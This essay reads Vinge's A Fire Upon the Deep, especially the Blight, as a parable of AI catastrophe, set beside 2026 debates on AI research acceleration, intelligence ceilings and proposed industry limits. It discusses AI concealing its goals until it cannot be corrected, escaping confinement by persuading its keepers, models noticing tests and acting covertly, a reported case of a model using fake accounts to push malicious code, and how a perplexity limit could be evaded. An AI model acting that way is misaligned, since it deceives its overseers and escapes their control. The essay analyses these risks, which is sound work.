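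AI research is nevertheless speeding up. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck in the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

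In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) is alarmed by the same report but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, a bottleneck could still appear, or the labs could choose to stop.

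Both sets of findings can be true. A lab that hands routine work to AI can double its pace while people still supply the ideas, and the shortage of ideas may start to limit its progress only when no routine work is left to hand over.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, made an older form of the argument. He distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving oneself, and pointed out that deep-learning algorithms had not improved themselves. METR's findings have weakened that point. His argument from diminishing returns is still mathematically sound. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, a system that starts at 1 and first gains ½ never gets past 2, but METR saw no strong sign of such a decline. Walsh was arguing against a runaway explosion, and he still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

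A bottleneck could explain the Fermi paradox only if it held back every civilization in the galaxy for billions of years. Such a bottleneck would be far stronger than any in this dispute, and a delay of a few decades in one company's research is not evidence that one exists.

### A ceiling far above us

A ceiling on intelligence could also be so high that nobody has come near it. Some small worlds certainly have a ceiling. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a perfect strategy is easy to learn and no mind could improve on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but that search is far too long to carry out, so players can keep getting closer to the ceiling without reaching it.

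The definition of intelligence that Hutter developed with Legg extends this to all tasks. It scores an agent between 0 and 1 by its average performance across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Intelligence in this sense has an upper bound, which is the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. Hutter could not rule out that humans are already close to this bound, but he doubted it. He saw no good reason why the increase in intelligence from worms to dogs to humans should stop at humans.

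*Plenty of Room Above Us* adds that accidents of biology set the level of human intelligence. A baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal, and nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, about four million times slower than signals can travel in a machine. Extra speed may not bring insight, as Vinge argued with his example of a dog whose mind runs faster, but a machine can also be much larger than a human brain.

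In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala considers the argument that the world may be too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. Small errors in weather measurements, for example, grow with time, and for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. Sotala accepts that such limits are real but replies that humans need not be anywhere near them. Walsh was more cautious, seeing no reason to think the limits lie close to human intelligence but little reason to think they must lie far above it.

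The proofs of 2026 place the limit of mathematical ability above the best humans, but one of them also identifies a limit that superintelligences would share. The Unique Games Conjecture, now a theorem, implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving NP-complete problems. Unless P equals NP, no mind running on ordinary computers will have a fast method of beating those approximations in every case. Walsh had predicted limits of this kind. These limits apply to the hardest cases, though, and a superintelligence could still do far better than people on most problems that come up in practice.

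A very high limit on intelligence is thus consistent with everything anyone has observed, but it would not protect anyone, because every superintelligence that people hope for or fear could exist below it.

### One scale or many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the assumption behind talk of a ceiling on intelligence, that intelligence is a single quantity. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are countless goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary, one formula might give a system a score of 3.56 and an equally sensible one might give something very different. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and poor at others. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture fits this description, since Moshkovitz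 found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help.

Hutter's score has the same problem, because it depends on how much each environment counts. He also shows that even within chess, the same progress can look like a plateau on one scale and an explosion on another. If perfect play scores 1, a program that goes from 0.9 to 0.99 has improved only a little. But if intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the program has gone from 10 to 100.

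The objection counts against a single ceiling on all abilities. It allows for ceilings on individual abilities, such as perfect play in tic-tac-toe. It also allows for superintelligence, since a mind that beat humans at every task would rank above them however the tasks were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely.

Vinge's Zones affect machines and people differently, so his novel relies less on a single scale of intelligence than most summaries of it do. In a 1996 email to the Extropians, Mark Crosby argued that the Powers aren't necessarily better than other beings, "just adapted to their Zones". He wrote that biology works at the Bottom, communication networks work in the Beyond, and nobody knows what the Powers run on. Old One could not go down and activate the Countermeasure itself, so it had to use a human.

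## The Blight as a parable of AI catastrophe

Most Powers leave weaker minds alone. They can exist only in the Transcend, so they would gain little by conquering the regions below, and most burn out or vanish within a couple of decades. The Blight, however, wants to rule far weaker minds, and it can defeat other Powers. Many readers take the story of its release as a warning about AI.

### How the Blight gets out

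Vinge (1992) describes the release in the novel's prologue. An archive lies buried on a small planet just inside the Transcend. The galaxy's networks lost contact with it perhaps five billion years earlier. "Archaeologist programmers" from the Straumli Realm settle there with their families and name their base the High Lab. They plan to stay for up to five years, learn a secret or two that will make their realm rich, and then sell the location. They joke about the curse of the mummy's tomb, but as a precaution they use only their own computers and are wary of linking the site to outside networks.

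The archive contains instructions, or "recipes", for reaching more of its contents. The researchers follow them and build a network faster than anything at home, then add machines modified according to further recipes. Eventually their own computers are just front ends to devices they did not design, and the network becomes superhuman almost without their noticing. The newborn Blight feeds them lies through every camera and message from home. No supply ship has come for six months, a safety precaution suggested in the archive.

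Two researchers, Sjana and Arne, suspect the truth, as do two programs that began as copies of their minds and now hide inside the network. The adults put their children into cold sleep aboard a freighter and say they are preparing for departure. The Blight sees through the excuse but lets them continue because it is not quite ready and the humans are still somewhat useful. As the freighter and an armed frigate take off, the Blight checks the humans' oldest records and finds that someone loaded a data container onto the frigate a hundred hours earlier.

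The Blight abandons its schedule and disposes of the people still on the ground. In ten seconds it changes more than a human civilization would in ten thousand years. It breaks into the frigate's computers too late to stop the ship's faster-than-light jump, and the frigate explodes. It lets the freighter go, not knowing that the Countermeasure is on board. *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* interprets the frigate as a decoy. In the first chapter, excerpted in LibraryAware's *A Fire Upon The Deep*, the daughter overhears that the family is somehow carrying "the answer to all the evil we started".

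The Blight then spreads through the communications network of the Beyond. It takes over the Straumli Realm, sends out propaganda, seizes other archives, and rules whole populations through the authorities it has captured. It kills Old One in a surprise attack. It can also control any member of the plantlike species that Ravna's two companions belong to. A rumour spreads that the Blight infects others through humans, and frightened fanatics destroy Ravna's home, the largest human civilization in the Beyond.

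The Countermeasure is a mindless tool that someone must direct. Pham can do so because the dying Old One packed part of its knowledge into his brain. He first uses local sources of energy to pull the Zone boundary inward, which briefly gives the Tines' world the physics of the High Beyond. This also speeds up the Blight's fleet, which goes from almost two days away to barely two hours. Then the boundary surges outward. Pham can't tell whether it will travel a thousand light-years or ten thousand, but it may reach the Transcend and trap the Blight where it is. The surge kills trillions, most of whom had nothing to do with the Blight.

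### The version Vinge dropped

Vinge recalled that in the earliest draft, the Straumli Realm was an empire that released the Blight in a desperate attempt to avoid losing a war, and Ravna was a secret agent working against it. He wrote about as far as the Blight's attack on Ravna's employers before deciding that this version was too weak. His reasons were about storytelling, since the background was easier to present once Ravna had an ordinary job.

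Vinge's draft was about an arms race, while the published novel is about a commercial venture whose staff thought they were being careful. The change posed a moral problem for Vinge, who wrote in a note beside the prologue that he did not want to disparage the pursuit of wealth, and that the motive in the war version had at least been "morally improper". He toned the passage down, a little reluctantly. The war version survives in the blurb on Prince Books' *A Fire Upon The Deep*, in which a "warring Straumli realm" uses the artefact as a weapon.

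### The argument readers draw from it

The story of the Blight is a warning about people who run a program they do not understand and trust isolation and an off switch to protect them. The program conceals its aims until it is too strong for anyone to stop.

A reader who reread the trilogy in 2026 summed up the Blight in much this way, and also found the books uncannily close to life with language models. In *The Children of the Sky*, the young survivors of the High Lab have grown up with machines that did much of their thinking. Stranded in the Slow Zone, they have only a ship's computer about as capable as Earth's computers in 2022. They rebel largely because they want their old tools back, whatever the risk.

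A novelist can make every step of an argument true just by writing it, so each one needs support from outside the book.

### Running a program nobody understands

Vinge stipulates the recipes, but people searching for alien signals could face almost the same choice. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, imagine a message that offers a "galactic library" in the form of an AI, with instructions for running it. Scientists could safely study a simple picture on paper, but they would need a computer for a long technical message. If the message were compressed, they would have to run the senders' decompression program to read it.

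Hippke and Learned conclude that nobody could be certain of making such a message safe, so anyone unwilling to take a risk would have to destroy it. Yet they consider the risk very small and the possible benefits very large, and they strongly encourage people to read it. The Straumli researchers also judged the benefits worth the risk. Hippke and Learned's optimism depends on hostile senders being rare, and nobody has any data on that. They also point out that a malicious message takes fewer resources to send than battleships.

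Having the program's full code might not be enough to show that it is safe. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) considers a space probe that meets a more intelligent alien AI and can read all its code. The probe still cannot prove that the alien is safe, because it would have to predict the behaviour of a better reasoner. Researchers call this kind of problem Vingean reflection, after Vinge. A weaker reasoner can partly get round it by checking a proof that a stronger one supplies, as computers did with the mathematical proofs of 2026. But someone would first have to define "safe" precisely enough for a proof.

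This step of the argument has real support, because AI developers are in a milder version of the same position. They choose the data and the training method, but training sets the billions of numbers that make up a model, and nobody can reliably predict its behaviour from them.

### Isolation and the off switch

The prologue supports the second step less than readers tend to assume. It mentions no off switch, and the researchers' stated worry about a network link is that another Power might steal their find.

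In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued more generally that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers has about a year to plan for every half-minute of their time. He also rejected building strict rules into the machine, because he thought they would make it less capable than unrestricted rivals and competition would favour the more dangerous designs. The point about speed is weaker than it sounds, since having more time to look for a way out doesn't guarantee that one exists.

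Hippke and Learned think the keepers are the weak point. Even if the computer were on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it, people would have to talk to the program to learn anything, and it might persuade them or win their sympathy. They add that any fixed chance of escape makes escape certain eventually. If the chance is 1% a year, the program has a 37% chance of still being confined after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. The arithmetic is correct, but escape is certain only if the experiment never ends. If the keepers destroyed the program after ten years, the chance of an escape would be just under 10%.

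*On Controllability of AI* (2020) extends the argument from alien messages to AI in general. Isolation can also fail without a clever AI trying to escape. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet.

### Hiding until it is strong

Vinge stipulates the Blight's deceit by letting the narrator see inside the network, which the humans can't do. The argument for expecting similar deceit from AI is about incentives. A system with goals its makers would want to correct is more likely to achieve them if it hides them until correction is impossible. This applies only to a system that has such goals and understands its own situation.

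The evidence from current models is unclear. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believes.

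In the novel, Sjana and Arne, who know stories of other races that took similar risks and suffered for it, see through the concealment before the Blight is ready. By then, the Blight controls almost every machine they could use against it. A machine may not need deceit to catch its makers off guard. Vinge thought the first superhuman one might surprise them, and he imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic".

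### Whether anyone can stop it

The novel contradicts the last step, since something defeated the Blight billions of years ago and Pham defeats it again. But he needs a Power's help, and he believes something beyond the Powers designed the Countermeasure. Humans have no chance of stopping the Blight alone once it begins to grow in earnest.

How fast a real AI could grow depends partly on whether it needs more computing power or a better algorithm. In a 2025 online discussion, one participant contrasted Vinge's novel with Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), in which superintelligence arrives only after machines start dismantling the inner planets to build a vast swarm of computers around the Sun. The participant argued that superintelligence in Vinge's novel depends instead on an algorithm, and follows once somebody runs it.

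If computing power matters most, governments have a better chance of controlling AI, because a giant computer is much harder to hide than a program. But the contrast between the novels is not quite so sharp, since the High Lab spends months building new hardware from the recipes, and the Blight covers the walls with machinery in its final burst of growth. Real AI has needed both better algorithms and huge data centres. It is also improving far more slowly than the Blight, which goes through ten thousand years of change in ten seconds, while METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at twice its earlier pace.

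An unstoppable Blight elsewhere in the galaxy might also be visible from Earth. *On Controllability of AI* quotes Miller and Felton, who argue that if other civilizations had repeatedly tried to build friendly AI and lost control of it, we might see traces of the failures. They acknowledge that earlier civilizations may instead have discovered the danger and never tried.

### Found, not trained

The researchers have no say in what the Blight wants, because it is already complete when they find it and its ambitions are five billion years old. AI developers, by contrast, train their systems in stages and can test each version before they build the next. This difference is important, but training for one goal can still produce a mind with other goals.

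Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) illustrates that problem better. It borrows a word from the novel without mentioning Vinge. In the novel, godshatter is the knowledge that Old One forces into Pham's brain. Yudkowsky uses the word for human desires. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, but early brains could not reason about genes, so they evolved to respond to simpler rewards, such as the taste of sugar and fat. When humans became able to plan, they pursued those rewards for their own sake, and later they invented contraception. The comparison does not show that training must fail, because engineers, unlike natural selection, can redesign a system when they notice a mismatch like this.

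The Blight is also unusually malicious. *Go read some Vernor Vinge* describes it as a "galaxy-destroying fascism virus". Another participant in the discussion of *Accelerando* called the Blight far worse than a threat of extinction, and was unsure what moral to draw from a universe so unlike ours. But most arguments about AI risk do not require malice. An AI indifferent to people could harm them by taking resources they need. Even the Blight's mood at the end of the prologue is closer to "simple hunger" than to hatred.

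The novel is in one respect more reassuring than our own situation, because the Zones shelter weaker minds from most Powers and stop the Blight from using its full abilities in the Beyond. On Earth, the same physics applies to people and machines, and no region is reserved for human minds. The reader who returned to the trilogy in 2026 also argued that the novel's characters survive with the help of friendly superintelligences, and that we have little reason to expect any.

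### Safety that rests on a ceiling

People in the lower Zones are safe from the Powers because the Powers can't run there, not because anyone has made the Powers kind. Part of the current case that AI is safe similarly relies on limits to what AI can do, although this comparison is an interpretation that neither METR nor the AI companies put forward.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted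 that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had seen only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing.

A judgment that AI risk is low can become outdated as models improve. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic's report warns that capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger. In the novel, people living near a Zone border face a similar danger, because the border can move.

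OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a deliberate ceiling on AI in *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026. AI companies would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, objects that this amounts to having no limits. That is too harsh, because even a temporary limit would delay a company that lacked evidence that its safeguards were adequate.

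Any such limit needs a measure. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested relying partly on perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A lower score means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum score.

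A company might easily get around a limit on perplexity, though. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, could make a model much better at long projects without making it any better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures.

Unlike a Zone, which holds everyone back whether they agree or not, a negotiated limit works only if every capable company and government keeps to it. In 1993 Vinge expected bans to fail because he thought each advance offered such an advantage that forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first. His argument would be weaker if rivals could check on one another using a measure that nobody could game. Such a measure would help least in the situation of his first draft, where a government losing a war thinks a forbidden machine might save it.
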